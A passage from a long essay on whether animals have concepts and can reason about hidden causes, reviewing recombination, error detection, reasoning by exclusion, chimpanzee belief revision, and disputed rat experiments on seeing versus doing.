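*Broad causal-counterfactual* recombination also needs a present stimulus, but the stimulus can indicate something distant, past or future. A fresh track can make an animal think that a wolf was here. The animal must have learned what the track indicates, or have an innate disposition to treat it as a sign of wolves. Danón puts honeybees in this category because the dance makes them represent food they cannot perceive. She also includes hens. A cockerel calls when it finds food, and calls faster for better food. Hens are more likely to approach a calling cockerel than a silent one, and more likely still if the call indicates a food they prefer, even when they cannot see the food. They seem to combine a representation of food with a representation of its quality, but only when they hear the call.

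An animal capable of *lean spontaneous* recombination can think that a is F whatever it currently perceives, provided that it has experienced a being F or has an innate representation of a as F. Chimpanzees in the Goualougo Triangle, in the Republic of the Congo, arrive at underground termite nests with one stick for puncturing the ground and another for fishing out termites. Nothing they see on the way seems to prompt their choice of tools. But wild chimpanzees often fish for termites, so they are probably drawing on past experience.

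Danón's other example of lean recombination is a memory experiment. Great apes watched an experimenter hide a grape and a frozen juice, which they preferred. They then chose one, either after five minutes or after an hour, when the juice had melted. The apes chose the juice after five minutes and the grape after an hour. The hiding places were in front of them, so they had some prompt to think about the food. But they could not tell from the places alone whether the juice had melted, so they must have used some memory of what was hidden where and how long ago.

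*Robust spontaneous* recombination does not depend on past experience either. An animal capable of it can think that a is F even if it has never known a to be F. Danón's main example is a New Caledonian crow in an experiment on tool choice. On the fifth trial, another crow removed the hooked wire, which left her with a straight one. She tried to lift a small bucket of food out of a tube with it, then bent the wire into a hook and succeeded. She made hooks in most later trials too. She had no training with bendable material, and nobody had seen her do anything similar. Danón infers that the crow represented the wire as having a property she had never known wire to have.

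The crow might instead have started bending the wire out of frustration and only then noticed that it had become useful. Crows of her species also make hooks in the wild, though by other methods. Four hand-reared rooks are better evidence, because they too bent wire into hooks and their species does not make tools in the wild. Results with Goffin's cockatoos are weaker. Only three of thirteen birds made a working hook, none on the first trial, and two of the three had received step-by-step help. Danón calls the evidence for robust recombination controversial and suggests that animals may manage it only in areas that matter for their survival.

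Danón's categories describe what an animal does in a particular task and do not rank whole species. The lack of evidence that avocets think about absent gulls is not a good reason to think they can't, since a bird on its nest has few ways to show such a thought.

### Is stimulus-independence necessary?

Jake Quilty-Dunn rejects stimulus-independence as a requirement for having concepts. His *Concepts and predication from perception to cognition* begins from the doctrine that concepts structure perception. According to Danón, he follows Fodor, who holds that having a concept requires no particular ability. On this view, an avocet has a concept of gulls if it has a representation that stands for gulls and combines with others, even if only seeing a gull can activate that representation. Similarly, a word that somebody uses only at the dentist's is still a word.

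Danón thinks of concepts as abilities that come in degrees. On her view, an animal whose representations depend strictly on present stimuli can still have concepts in a weak sense. She and Quilty-Dunn both allow that the avocet may have a concept, but only Danón thinks it would have it to a greater degree if it could think about gulls when none were present.

In a later paper, Beck instead uses stimulus-dependence to mark the border between perception and cognition, and treats the border between conceptual thought and everything else as a separate one. This leaves room for states that are cognitive without being conceptual. A pigeon's rough memory of how often it has pecked could be one of them, since the pigeon can use it when it is not pecking. If Beck is right, stimulus-independence is not sufficient for a concept, though it may still be necessary.

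Quilty-Dunn seems right that how an animal calls up a representation does not determine what the representation is. But stimulus-independence still affects what the animal can do with the representation. For example, a chimpanzee that can think about heavy stones only when it sees one cannot set out to fetch one that is out of sight.

### Recombination and hidden causes

An animal limited to narrow recombination cannot think about a hidden cause, because it can represent only what it currently perceives. It would need at least broad recombination, which would let it treat a present effect as a sign of something out of sight.

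Suppose an animal sees a stick poke out from behind a screen and move, as in an experiment with New Caledonian crows, and becomes wary of somebody behind the screen. If it reacts this way only to moving sticks, it may not be recombining anything. The philosopher Ruth Millikan describes representations that register how things are and direct a response at the same time, as when a frosty night sets off an animal's preparations for winter. Danón points out that such a representation need not have separable parts. The wary animal might have a single state that amounts to "danger there, stay back", with no part that stands for an agent.

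Another animal might also become wary when a curtain bulges or a pebble flies over the top of the screen, although it has never seen anyone cause either event. This is much better evidence that it represents an agent, because it responds as if somebody were behind the screen even without the stick. Under the generality constraint, an animal that can think that somebody moved the stick, and can also think about curtains, should be able to think that somebody moved the curtain.

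Applying the idea of an unseen agent to a new effect is different from having the idea without a prompt. If an animal checked behind a quiet screen before eating, that would suggest it could think about an unseen agent when nothing had moved. Yet it might only ever think of that agent as something that moves sticks. Applying the idea to new effects seems more important for having a concept of an unseen agent, since it shows that the representation can be part of different thoughts.

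Causes that nobody can perceive are even harder to think of. An animal can learn that moving sticks are a sign of agents because it has seen agents move sticks. It can't perceive gravity, so it would need robust recombination to think of gravity unless it had an innate representation of it. Robust recombination only rearranges concepts the animal already has, so the animal would have to build the idea of gravity from simpler concepts, such as *something*, *makes* and *fall*.

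## Must a thinker detect its own errors and draw inferences?

An animal could apply the idea of an unseen agent to curtains and pebbles as well as sticks, yet be wrong most of the time and never notice. The philosopher Colin Allen thinks noticing matters, and looks for concepts in animals that can detect their own mistakes. Other researchers look for animals that can combine two pieces of information to infer a third. Both abilities matter for hidden causes, because a thinker can reach a hidden cause only by inference and often cannot check the result by looking.

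### Why sorting is not enough

Allen's proposal grew out of dissatisfaction with sorting experiments. In *Natural Concepts in Pigeons* (1976), Herrnstein, Loveland and Cable reported that pigeons learned to pick out pictures of trees, bodies of water or a particular person, and did almost as well with new pictures as with the training pictures. The tree experiment even included pictures of things that resembled trees, such as celery and a vine climbing a wall.

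Allen and Hauser (1991), in *Concept Attribution in Nonhuman Animals*, reply that a person could do something similar with car parts. Someone who has no idea what a distributor does can learn to pick distributors out of a pile by their shape, without recognising them *as* distributors. Anyone who knows what a distributor does can also accept one with an unfamiliar shape, and may reject a dummy that only looks right.

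Allen and Hauser make the same point about death. Workers of the ant *Pogonomyrmex barbatus* carry dead nestmates to a refuse pile. They respond to chemicals such as oleic acid, and will carry off almost anything daubed with it, including a live nestmate. People infer death from many different signs and can revise how much weight they give each one. They no longer treat a missing pulse as proof of death, because resuscitation sometimes works. Allen and Hauser conclude that people have a representation of death that is separate from the evidence for it. A concept of a hidden cause would likewise need to be separate from the evidence for that cause.

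Allen and Hauser proposed an experiment on vervet monkeys, whose mothers look towards the distress calls of their own infants. Soon after an infant died, experimenters could play a recording of its call from a hidden speaker. If the mother looked as usual, this would not be evidence that she had a concept of death. If she started searching, she might think that the infant was missing. If she ignored the call before she had had time to unlearn her response, she might be treating the loss as final. But she might also not have heard it, and Allen and Hauser admit that a lack of response is hard to interpret.

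### Allen's three conditions

In *Animal Concepts Revisited* (1999), Allen argues that it is reasonable to credit an animal with a concept of X if it:

1. systematically tells some Xs from some non-Xs;
2. can detect some of its own errors in doing so; and
3. can learn to tell them apart better because it detects those errors.

Error detection separates having a concept from merely discriminating. Suppose a monkey takes a bush for a leopard and then realises its mistake. Allen thinks it must have compared its classification with some internal standard that represents leopards independently of what the monkey perceives at that moment. The ant treats whatever smells of oleic acid as a corpse, and has no internal standard for death against which to check that response.

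The difficulty is that an animal can correct its errors without detecting them in Allen's sense. In a simple model of associative learning, an animal's expectation of food, V, changes after each trial by

ΔV = α(λ − V)

where λ is 1 if food arrives and 0 if it doesn't, and α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. Suppose a pigeon pecks at a picture of a vine with an expectation of 0.5, and gets nothing. If α is 0.2, its expectation falls by 0.1, to 0.4. After enough trials it will hardly peck at vines at all. It has become better at sorting because of its mistakes, but it has only compared the food it expected with the food it got. To show that an animal noticed a mistake, an experimenter would want some sign of this before any reward or penalty arrived.

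In *How to ascribe beliefs to animals*, Starzak and Newen discuss the piping plover, which lures predators that approach on foot away from its nest by pretending to have a broken wing. Plovers can learn that particular people who come close never attack. But when a plover in this situation takes something for a predator, it always responds with the same display. Starzak and Newen argue that its representation of predators is tied to that one behaviour, whereas a belief can combine with different desires to produce many behaviours. So a plover could get better at recognising predators without having a representation it could use in other thoughts.

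Vervets are a more promising case. Robert Seyfarth and Dorothy Cheney studied their separate alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. Vervets climb trees when they hear the leopard call, look up and hide in bushes when they hear the eagle call, and stand up and search the grass when they hear the snake call. Young vervets sometimes call at the wrong animal, but improve with age. Vervets sometimes give false alarms, for example to trick a rival group, and gradually stop responding to an individual that repeatedly does so. Parellada thinks these monkeys meet all three of Allen's conditions.

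The evidence is strong only for discrimination. Vervets that ignore an unreliable caller may be detecting errors, but these are another monkey's errors. Young vervets might improve in the same way as the pigeon, perhaps because other monkeys don't respond to their mistaken calls. Allen himself says that error detection and learning from it have not been thoroughly investigated. Better evidence would be a young vervet that gave the eagle call at a harmless bird and then went back to feeding before any other monkey reacted.

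Vervets could also help to test Davidson's view that detecting one's own errors requires the concept of belief. A vervet mother gives the same alarm calls whether or not she can see that her offspring has already spotted the predator, so she seems to take no account of what her offspring knows. If vervets can still detect their own errors, a creature doesn't need to think about beliefs to do so.

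Allen calls his approach empirical and says that his conditions are neither necessary nor sufficient for having a concept. He compares them to blood on a suspect's socks, which is good evidence of murder but not part of what murder is. Parellada objects that we know what murder is before we look at the socks, whereas what it means for an animal to have a concept is still in dispute. Whether vervets detect their errors is an empirical question, but the claim that an animal that does so has a concept is a proposal about what to count as a concept. Parellada considers it a good proposal.

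Allen could answer that we are familiar with human concepts and can look for their usual effects in other species. But people disagree about which of those effects matter, as the dispute over Davidson's argument shows.

### Newen and Bartels's criteria

Newen and Bartels base their criteria on what an animal can represent about an object and its properties. Their main example is Alex, a grey parrot that Irene Pepperberg taught to use English words for objects, colours, shapes and materials. Battaglino (2013), in *Dominio conceptual en criaturas sin lenguaje*, sets out four conditions, which can be illustrated with the concept of red:

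1. The animal represents red as a property of an object, and can recognise it in different objects.
2. It can represent other properties of the same object, such as its shape.
3. Its use of the representation is relatively independent of the stimulus. Seeing something red is not enough by itself to determine its response.
4. It has a minimal network of related concepts, in which red is one colour among others, and colour is distinct from shape and material.

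Alex could name an object's colour or shape, whichever the experimenter asked for, and was right about 80 per cent of the time. Newen and Bartels contrast him with Rico, a dog that learned the names of up to 200 objects. Rico could fetch a particular object, but this doesn't show that he could classify it as a certain kind of thing.

The question "What color?" may only have switched Alex from one set of trained responses to another. *Conceptuality as a demarcation criterion for knowledge-that versus knowledge-how* acknowledges that an added stimulus could work as a mere switch, so it requires the stimulus to stand for a category. A different task provides better evidence that Alex represented the categories themselves. In Pepperberg's *Acquisition of the same/different concept by an African Grey parrot* (1987), Alex looked at pairs of objects and heard either "What's same?" or "What's different?"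 He answered "color", "shape" or "mah-mah", his word for material. Because he had to name the category himself, a switch between color words and shape words would not explain his success.

Alex could see the colour he was naming, so he didn't have to infer it. For weight, the criteria might require an ape to treat a box as heavy when it wanted to balance a beam, and the same box as large when it wanted to block a hole. The ape would also have to represent heavy and light as opposite ends of one scale. It could learn to do all of this by lifting boxes, without inferring weight from its effects. Meeting the criteria could therefore justify crediting the ape with a concept of weight, but it wouldn't show that the ape could think of weight as a hidden cause.

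Newen's more recent work allows for concepts of things that nobody perceives. Marchi and Newen (2024), in *Concepts are specifically structured and handled mental files*, describe a concept as a store of information together with a system that organises it for recognition and categorisation. They say a minimal ability to recognise things is not enough, because many simple and inflexible systems can respond selectively to stimuli. The stored information can be perceptual or consist only of descriptions, as it may for the concept of an atom, but they associate descriptions with language. An animal without language could have a store of information about how heavy things feel, but it is unclear what its store for gravity would contain.

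### Do theories of human concepts apply to animals?

In 1994 the psychologists Nick Chater and Cecilia Heyes raised a more basic doubt, arguing that none of the three psychological theories of concepts they considered made clear what it would mean for an animal without language to have a concept. Aguilera (2011) reconstructs their argument theory by theory in *Conceptos Animales*.

On the definitional theory, a concept consists of conditions that a thing must meet. A bachelor, for instance, must be an unmarried adult man. Chater and Heyes thought this theory was about how words relate to an inner language of thought, and therefore could not apply to animals without words.

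On the exemplar theory, a concept is a set of memories of particular cases. A new animal counts as a dog if it is similar enough to the dogs one remembers. Chater and Heyes saw a parallel with stimulus generalisation, in which an animal responds to a new stimulus as it has learned to respond to similar ones. But in stimulus generalisation, the remembered cases belong together only because they share a response or reward. Grouping cases this way doesn't explain how someone can think of the same animal as a dog, a mammal and a living thing, or infer one of these from another.

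According to the prototype theory, a concept records the features that members of a category tend to have. A sparrow has most of the typical features of birds, and an ostrich has enough to count as one. Chater and Heyes accepted that a prototype doesn't require words, but argued that no experiment could distinguish an animal's prototypes from stimulus generalisation.

Aguilera replies that it is unclear what kind of argument this is. If Chater and Heyes mean that concepts and language are inseparable in principle, they need a philosophical analysis to show it. If they are only surveying the available theories of concepts, psychologists might just need a better one for animals.

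She also appeals to pluralism about concepts, which the philosopher Daniel Weiskopf defends. According to pluralism, people use prototypes, exemplars and other structures as concepts, and these share a role in thought. Suppose someone reasons that all men are mortal, Socrates is a man, and so Socrates is mortal. They might represent men by an ideal in one premise and by a remembered example in the other, and the conclusion would still follow. If this is right, no theory of a single structure can settle whether animals have concepts. We have to ask whether an animal's representations recombine, support inferences and work without an immediate stimulus. Edouard Machery starts from similar evidence but concludes that psychologists should stop using the notion of a concept, because these structures have too little in common.

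Pluralism clarifies what it means to ask whether animals have concepts, but it doesn't settle whether they do. Anyone who thinks a pigeon's prototype of a tree is a concept still has to find something the pigeon can do with it that stimulus generalisation would not predict, such as, perhaps, drawing an inference.

### Reasoning by exclusion

According to Sextus Empiricus, the Stoic philosopher Chrysippus thought a hunting dog could reason by exclusion. The dog follows its quarry to a place where three roads meet. It sniffs two of them, finds no scent and runs down the third without sniffing. The dog seems to have reasoned that the quarry took one of the three roads and did not take the first two, so it must have taken the third.

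Modern experiments often use two cups. In 2004 Josep Call reported an experiment with 12 chimpanzees, eight gorillas, six orangutans and four bonobos. He hid food in one of two cups. In some trials he then showed the ape only that the other cup was empty, or shook only the empty cup, which made no sound. As a group, the apes chose the cup with the food, although they had neither seen nor heard the food in it.

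The silent-cup trials are more relevant to hidden causes. In the visual trials, the ape has to work out where the food is, but the food isn't causing anything that the ape perceives. In the silent-cup trials, the ape may be reasoning that food would have made a noise. It could also have learned that silent cups are usually empty, without representing food as the cause of rattling.

Success with two cups has simpler explanations. An ape might avoid a cup it knows to be empty and therefore choose the other. Or it might represent each cup as a possible location of the food, and stop considering one without becoming more confident about the other. Neither explanation requires the ape to represent that the food must be in one cup *or* the other.

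The psychologists Shilpa Mody and Susan Carey designed a task with four cups to test these explanations. The experimenter hides one reward in cup A or B and another in cup C or D, and then shows that A is empty. B must therefore contain a reward, while C and D each have a 50% chance of containing one. A subject that only avoids the empty cup has no reason to prefer any of the other three, so it should choose B about a third of the time. Children aged three and over chose B more often than this, but children of two and a half did not. Pepperberg, Carey and colleagues later reported that Griffin, another grey parrot, also succeeded. This is some of the strongest evidence of exclusion in an animal, though it comes from a single bird with long experience of experiments.

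The philosopher Michael Rescorla (not the psychologist Robert Rescorla) suggests that Chrysippus's dog represents the possible locations of its quarry on mental maps, assigns them probabilities, and updates these as it sniffs. On this account, the dog doesn't need symbols for "or" and "not". The four-cup task does not rule out this explanation.

To see how this could work, suppose the dog initially gives each road a probability of 1/3. If the quarry took a road, the dog has a 90 per cent chance of smelling it there, and it never smells the quarry on the wrong road. When it finds no scent on A, the probability of A becomes

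P(A | no scent on A) = (1/3 × 0.1) / (1/3 × 0.1 + 2/3) ≈ 0.05

The probabilities of B and C each rise to about 0.48. When the dog finds no scent on B either, the probability of C rises to about 0.83, which might be high enough for the dog to run down C without sniffing. A dog with a cold that missed the scent half the time would only reach 0.5 for C, so it would have more reason to sniff again.

A dog that reasoned logically might be just as cautious if it knew its nose was unreliable, so this behaviour would not show which of the two accounts is right. The four-cup task doesn't show this either, because updating probabilities also makes B certain and leaves C and D at one half each.

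On both accounts, the dog can make some inferences, moving from one represented content to another that the first supports. The accounts differ over whether the dog's representations have a logical form. Neither account would satisfy Brandom, but if a concept only has to support transitions between thoughts, the dog could have one on Rescorla's account too.

### Belief revision in chimpanzees

*Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs* (Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues, 2025) tested what chimpanzees do when evidence conflicts. Projeto GAP's *Chimpanzees change their minds based on evidence, demonstrating, like us, rational thinking* describes the first of the five experiments. The weak evidence was the rattle of a piece of wood inside one box when an experimenter shook it, and the strong evidence was a view into the other box through a glass pane. A chimpanzee received one kind of evidence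 about one box and chose, then received the other kind about the other box and chose again.

The chimpanzees tended to switch boxes when the stronger evidence came second and to stay when it came first, as a rational model of belief revision predicts. A chimpanzee that always followed the latest clue would switch in both cases, and one that always stuck with its first choice would never switch. For example, suppose the boxes start with even odds, the rattle doubles the odds in favour of its box, and seeing food in the other box multiplies the odds in favour of that box by nine. The final odds are 9 to 2 in favour of the box with the visible food, regardless of the order.

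Across the five experiments, chimpanzees made the rational choice two to three times as often as the alternative, according to IFLScience's *Chimps can revise beliefs when confronted with conflicting evidence*. That is 67 to 75 per cent of choices. Particle.news' *Study Finds Chimpanzees Revise Beliefs When Stronger Evidence Emerges* gives a rate of about 80 per cent for 20 chimpanzees at the Ngamba Island sanctuary in Uganda.

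In one respect, this is better evidence of error detection than the vervets' improvement with age, because the chimpanzees changed their minds after new evidence about the other box, without first finding their own box empty. But changing a choice doesn't show that they became better at telling full boxes from empty ones, as Allen's third condition requires. The first experiment also has a simpler explanation. Seeing food might just attract chimpanzees more than hearing a rattle does, whichever comes first.

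Schleihauf and colleagues go further and conclude that the chimpanzees explicitly represented and weighed the evidence. The most relevant results come from tests in which the experimenters undermined an earlier clue, for instance by showing that what looked like an apple might be only a picture. If a chimpanzee then gives the clue less weight, a fixed attraction to the sight of apples won't explain its choice. The chimpanzee might have lost interest because it now saw the picture as a different kind of object. Or it might be thinking about whether an apple or a picture produced what it saw earlier, which would be much closer to reasoning about a hidden cause.

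However, the chimpanzees in these experiments only had to choose between possibilities involving familiar things, such as food in one box or another. Reasoning by exclusion can remove a possibility from consideration, but cannot introduce a new one. The same is true of updating probabilities by Bayes's rule:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

A hypothesis that starts with a probability of zero stays at zero, however well it would explain the evidence. A chimpanzee that never considers gravity as an explanation cannot arrive at it by weighing evidence about falling fruit. The chimpanzee would first need some way of forming the idea.

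## What does it take to represent a cause as a cause?

To represent the food's weight as what made the cup sink, a chimpanzee at the balance beam would have to represent both the weight and its relation to the sinking. Philosophers describe this relation in two main ways: the cause makes a difference to the effect, or it passes something to the effect, such as energy. An animal might be able to represent the relation in one of these ways but not the other.

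### Making a difference and making contact

The American philosopher James Woodward defends a difference-making account known as interventionism. An intervention sets one variable from outside, cutting it off from its usual causes. For Woodward, X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y. The test is counterfactual, so it concerns what would happen if somebody intervened, whether or not anyone does. If swapping the food for a feather would leave the beam level, then the food's weight makes a difference to the beam.

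To test whether X causes Y, an intervention on X must not affect Y by some other route. Blaisdell and Waldmann give the example of yellow teeth, which go with lung cancer because smoking causes both. Persuading smokers to quit would be a bad test of whether yellow teeth cause cancer, because quitting would help their lungs as well as their teeth. A proper test would be to whiten their teeth while they kept smoking, which would not lower their risk of cancer.

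In *Great apes and children infer causal relations* (2016), Völter and colleagues describe a similar problem that an ape could face in a forest, where fruit might fall because of the wind alone or because of monkeys as well. The ape could chase the monkeys away and see whether fruit still fell in the same wind. It could also compare windy days with and without monkeys, without intervening.

On mechanical accounts, a cause must be connected to its effect by a continuous physical process that carries energy, momentum or something similar. One billiard ball moves another by striking it and passing on momentum. Mechanical and difference-making accounts usually agree, but not always. If a gardener goes on holiday and the plants die, the gardener's absence makes a difference to the plants but passes nothing to them. If two children throw stones at a window, the first stone to arrive passes energy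 to the glass, but the window would have broken without it. Defenders of each account have replies to such cases. Woodward himself thinks that the accounts describe different kinds of causal information, and that human adults use both.

To represent a cause as a difference-maker, an animal needs to distinguish relations it could exploit by acting from those it could not. It doesn't need to know how the cause works, just as most people who use a light switch know little about the wiring. To represent a cause mechanically, it needs some idea of contact, solidity or force. An animal with only mechanical ideas might be very good at using sticks and stones but have no way of thinking about what made it ill.

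Woodward also distinguishes between ways of learning about causes. An animal might learn only from the results of its own actions, or also from watching what other animals do. People can also learn from events that nobody brought about, as when they see the wind shake fruit from a tree and then shake a branch themselves.

The choice of account affects which experiments seem relevant. Povinelli claimed that chimpanzees cannot reason about hidden forces. Blaisdell and Waldmann object that experiments on this question usually required detailed physical knowledge. An animal could lack that knowledge and still distinguish a cause from a mere correlate. Blaisdell and Waldmann looked for this more basic ability in rats.

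### Seeing and doing

Suppose a light comes on in 20% of trials. Whenever it does, it produces both a tone and food, and neither ever occurs without it. A rat that hears the tone can be certain of food, even if it has not seen the light:

P(food | tone) = P(tone and food) / P(tone) = 0.2 / 0.2 = 1

Now give the rat a lever that turns on the tone. If it presses the lever in each of 100 trials, it will hear 100 tones but get food only about 20 times, because pressing the lever does nothing to the light:

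P(food | do(tone)) = P(light) × P(food | light) + P(no light) × P(food | no light)

= 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2

The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the "do" notation to mark that somebody has set a variable from outside. In a diagram of this example, one arrow runs from the light to the tone and another to the food. Pressing the lever deletes the first arrow, so the tone is no longer a sign of the light. In *Causal reasoning in rats' behaviour systems* (2018), Bowers and Timberlake compare this to ringing your own doorbell, when the chime is no longer evidence of a visitor.

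A rat that has never pressed the lever cannot learn from the tone and food alone that food has a 0.2 probability when the rat produces the tone, because it has only known the two to occur together. If the light caused the tone and the tone caused the food, the rat would have observed the same frequencies, but producing the tone would make food certain. To choose between 0.2 and 1, the rat must represent what causes what.

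The difference between seeing and doing matters for theories of learning. As Waldmann and colleagues explain in *Causal learning in rats and humans* (2008), many psychologists followed Hume in holding that learners can make causal predictions from associations between events, without a concept of causality. A narrow associative theory can explain why a rat expects food after a tone, but not why the rat would expect food less strongly when it produces the tone itself for the first time.

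### The rat experiment

Aaron Blaisdell, Kosuke Sawa, Kenneth Leising and Michael Waldmann tested this prediction in *Causal Reasoning in Rats* (2006). They started with 32 hungry rats but analysed the results of 23, because they excluded some that had learned poorly and lost other data to equipment failure. Their *Supporting Online Material for Causal Reasoning in Rats* describes the design.

For six days, the rats had three kinds of trial, four of each a day. In one, a light came on for ten seconds and a tone followed. In another, the light came on and sugar solution followed. In the third, a noise and sugar solution came at the same time. The researchers swapped the tone and the noise for some rats, and for some they used clicks instead of the light.

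Unlike in the worked example, the tone and the sugar followed the light in separate trials. The researchers relied on an effect called sensory preconditioning, in which an animal comes to expect food after a cue because both have been paired with something else. They hoped the rats would treat the light as a common cause of the tone and the sugar.

The researchers then gave each rat a lever it had never seen before. For some rats, pressing the lever played the tone. Each of these rats had a partner in the next chamber that heard the tone at the same moments, but whose own lever did nothing. Neither rat received sugar. The researchers counted how often each rat poked its nose into the feeder during the tone, as a measure of how much it expected sugar.

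Rats that had produced the tone poked less than rats that had only heard it (*p* < 0.05). Whether a rat had produced the noise or only heard it made no significant difference to how much it poked. We would expect both results if the rats took the light to cause the tone and the noise to cause the sugar. However, the argument depends on the difference between these two comparisons, and the test of that difference gave *p* = 0.05, right at the conventional threshold.

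A second experiment with 40 rats compared common-cause training with a causal chain, in which the tone preceded the light and the light preceded the sugar. After chain training, producing the tone should not lower a rat's expectation of sugar, since the tone would still cause the light. The predicted pattern appeared, but only from 10 to 20 seconds after the tone ended. During the tone, rats that had pressed the lever poked less overall, and this reduction did not differ significantly between the two kinds of training. Sugar would be due in the later period after chain training but during the tone after common-cause training, so the pattern appeared when rats with common-cause training had little reason to expect sugar.

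Later work by the same group makes the causal interpretation more plausible. Blaisdell and Waldmann report that the reduction was present the first time a rat's lever press produced the tone, so the rats didn't need to learn during the test that these tones brought no sugar. Rats that had produced the tone also responded normally when they later heard it without pressing anything. And an unfamiliar sound before the tone reduced poking less than a lever press did, as if the rats gave their own actions a special status. Bowers and Timberlake doubt this last interpretation in *Intervening to Learn About Effects of One's Actions* (2018), because the rats had no reason to think the unfamiliar sound caused anything. The lever and the sound may also have differed in how noticeable they were.

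### Other explanations

A rat can't press a lever and put its nose in a feeder at the same time. Dwyer, Starns and Honey (2009), in *"Causal reasoning" in rats*, proposed that this competition between responses explained the result. They repeated the procedure and recorded lever presses during the sounds. Rats that had produced a sound pressed the lever more and poked their noses into the feeder less.

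They did not find the crucial difference between the tone and the noise. Their first experiment, according to Blaisdell and Waldmann, gave the opposite pattern, with a small, non-significant reduction for the tone and a significant one for the noise. Blaisdell and Waldmann reply that competition cannot explain either set of results, because within each group the rats that pressed more did not poke significantly less. In *Rational Accounts of Animal Behaviour?* (2011), Dwyer and Burgess answer that this is the wrong comparison because some rats are more active than others and do more of everything, which could hide competition within a group.

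Dwyer and Burgess accept that response competition does not show that rats cannot reason about causes. Someone who has turned on a sprinkler at the front of the house can't bring in the washing at the back, but may still know that wet windows do not mean rain. They prefer the simpler explanation because of Morgan's Canon, the rule that we should not credit an animal with a higher mental ability when a lower one would explain its behaviour. They also mention that an associative model by Munir Kutlu and Nestor Schmajuk can reproduce the 2006 results in simulations, though it combines so many mechanisms that it is hard to call simple. Burgess, Dwyer and Honey (2012) tested common-cause and chain training again in *Re-assessing causal accounts of learnt behavior in rats*. Bowers and Timberlake cite their work among several unsuccessful attempts to extend causal models from people to other animals.

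Bowers and Timberlake also repeated the common-cause experiment with 20 rats and recorded the rats' behaviour continuously instead of only counting pokes after each tone began. They confirmed that rats nosed the feeder less during a tone they had produced. But in the ten seconds before the tone, these rats had nosed the feeder more than their partners had.

Bowers and Timberlake attribute this to how rats hunt. A hungry rat searches, pokes its nose into places where it has found food, and then grabs things about the size of prey, such as a lever. A rat that grabs the lever is most motivated to feed and has just stopped nosing the feeder. In the experiment, the tone always sounded at that moment. The partners' behaviour supports this explanation, because they too nosed the feeder more just before touching the lever and less just afterwards, even though their levers did nothing and there was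 no tone for them to discount.

The same recordings are evidence against response competition. Rats that had produced the tone spent at least as much time at the far end of the chamber as their partners did. If touching the lever didn't keep them from going there, it is hard to see why it would keep them from a feeder only a few inches away.

The hunting explanation does not account for all of Blaisdell and colleagues' results. A rat that presses a lever for a noise should be as motivated as one that presses for a tone, but the researchers found a reduction only for the tone. Bowers and Timberlake reply that the two kinds of training also differed in how strongly and directly they linked the sound to food. The case for causal reasoning therefore rests on a contrast that one laboratory found and another could not reproduce. I don't think that is enough to conclude that rats distinguish seeing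 from doing.

The rats' lever pressing gives another reason for doubt. If they thought that the noise caused sugar, they should have pressed the lever more when it produced the noise. They pressed it 18 times on average, compared with 11 times when it did nothing, but this difference was not significant, and rats whose lever produced the tone pressed 21 times. Blaisdell and Waldmann acknowledge that the rats did not seem to use what they had learned by observation to guide their actions. People do use such observations, for example when they see the wind bring down fruit and then shake the tree.

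The rats may have failed because they had too little training. They had only 24 pairings of noise and sugar, whereas rats typically need at least 120 before they will work for a sound associated with food. Toddlers have a similar limitation. In one study that Blaisdell and Waldmann cite, toddlers used a link between two events to bring about an effect only if they had seen a person start the sequence.

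Rats do better when they already know what their action produces. In *Associative foundation of causal learning in rats*, Polack, McConnell and Miller (2012) let rats produce a harmless sound and then paired the sound with something unpleasant. Afterwards, the rats avoided the action that might produce the sound. They combined what they had learned by acting with what they had learned by observing, but they did not have to discover a new way to act from observation alone.

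### A light that might be on

The calculation for the tone assumed that the rat did not know whether the light had come on. If the rat can see that the light is off, the tone tells it nothing more:

P(food | tone, light off) = 0

This is true whether the rat has heard the tone or produced it. Bowers and Timberlake point out that the light never came on during the 2006 test. A rat with the right causal model should therefore have expected no sugar in either case. For rats trained with clicks instead of a light, the absence of clicks should have been just as informative.

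The causal interpretation works only if the rats treated the missing light as a possible unseen cause. In the second experiment, the researchers removed the bulb before the test because, in a pilot study, rats with chain training had hardly reacted to the tone while the unlit bulb was in view. Keith Holyoak, one of the sceptics about animals' grasp of unseen causes, had suggested removing it.

Blaisdell and Waldmann describe a follow-up in which rats learned that a tone preceded a light and that the light preceded sugar. The rats then heard the tone alone. Those that could see the unlit bulb rarely poked the feeder, while those whose bulb was missing poked much more, perhaps because they thought the light might be on somewhere out of sight. Rats that heard the tone in a very different chamber poked little, with or without a bulb, which suggests that the rats with the missing bulb weren't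 responding to just any change in their surroundings.

Dwyer and Burgess suggest that such results could be explained without assuming that rats have any idea of a hidden light, because a rat can see an unlit bulb and so can learn about it. They discuss an experiment by Cynthia Fast and Blaisdell in which pressing a lever brought food when either of two lights was on alone, but not when both were. With one light on and the other bulb covered, the rats pressed less than when they could see that the other bulb was unlit. They may have been unsure whether the covered light was on. Another possible explanation is that covering the bulb removed part of the signal for food, which in training had always included the sight of the other bulb unlit.

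A related experiment used food instead of a light as the hidden thing. In *Rats distinguish between absence of events and lack of evidence*, Waldmann and colleagues taught rats that a light preceded sugar, then stopped providing the sugar. For some rats, they also covered the feeder with a metal plate during this phase. Rats that could see the empty feeder had good evidence that sugar no longer followed the light, but rats facing the plate did not. After the plate was removed, the rats whose feeder had been covered responded more to the light than the others did, as if they still expected sugar.

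A mechanical arm had always delivered the sugar in a small cup, and it kept rising with an empty cup after the sugar stopped. Rats with a covered feeder had not seen the cup rise empty, so seeing it again in the test might simply have revived their old response. Dominic Dwyer, a critic of the causal account, and Waldmann, who helped develop it, agreed on a way to decide between these explanations. They reasoned that if the rats had been uncertain about the sugar, covering the feeder should matter even when the arm stayed still.

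*Beyond the information (not) given* (Gasalla, Figueroa and colleagues, 2024) tested this in two experiments. Covering the feeder had a large effect in both when the arm kept moving, but no significant effect in either when the arm stayed still after training. This is what the associative explanations predict.

Gasalla and colleagues do not consider the question settled, because the rats could probably hear the arm behind the plate. A rat that knew the arm delivered sugar could take silence as evidence that no sugar had come, and noise as a sign that some might have. A causal model that includes the arm could therefore explain the results too. One group heard the arm behind the plate before the test, but no arm moved during the test itself. If these rats had taken the noise as a sign of hidden sugar, they should at least have started the test expecting more sugar. In the first experiment,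 their responses were intermediate and hard to interpret.

### Latent-cause models

Both sides in this dispute need to explain why animals stop responding to a cue and then often start again after a rest or in a different place. The simple learning rule that explains why a pigeon stops pecking at pictures of vines does not explain why it would start again.

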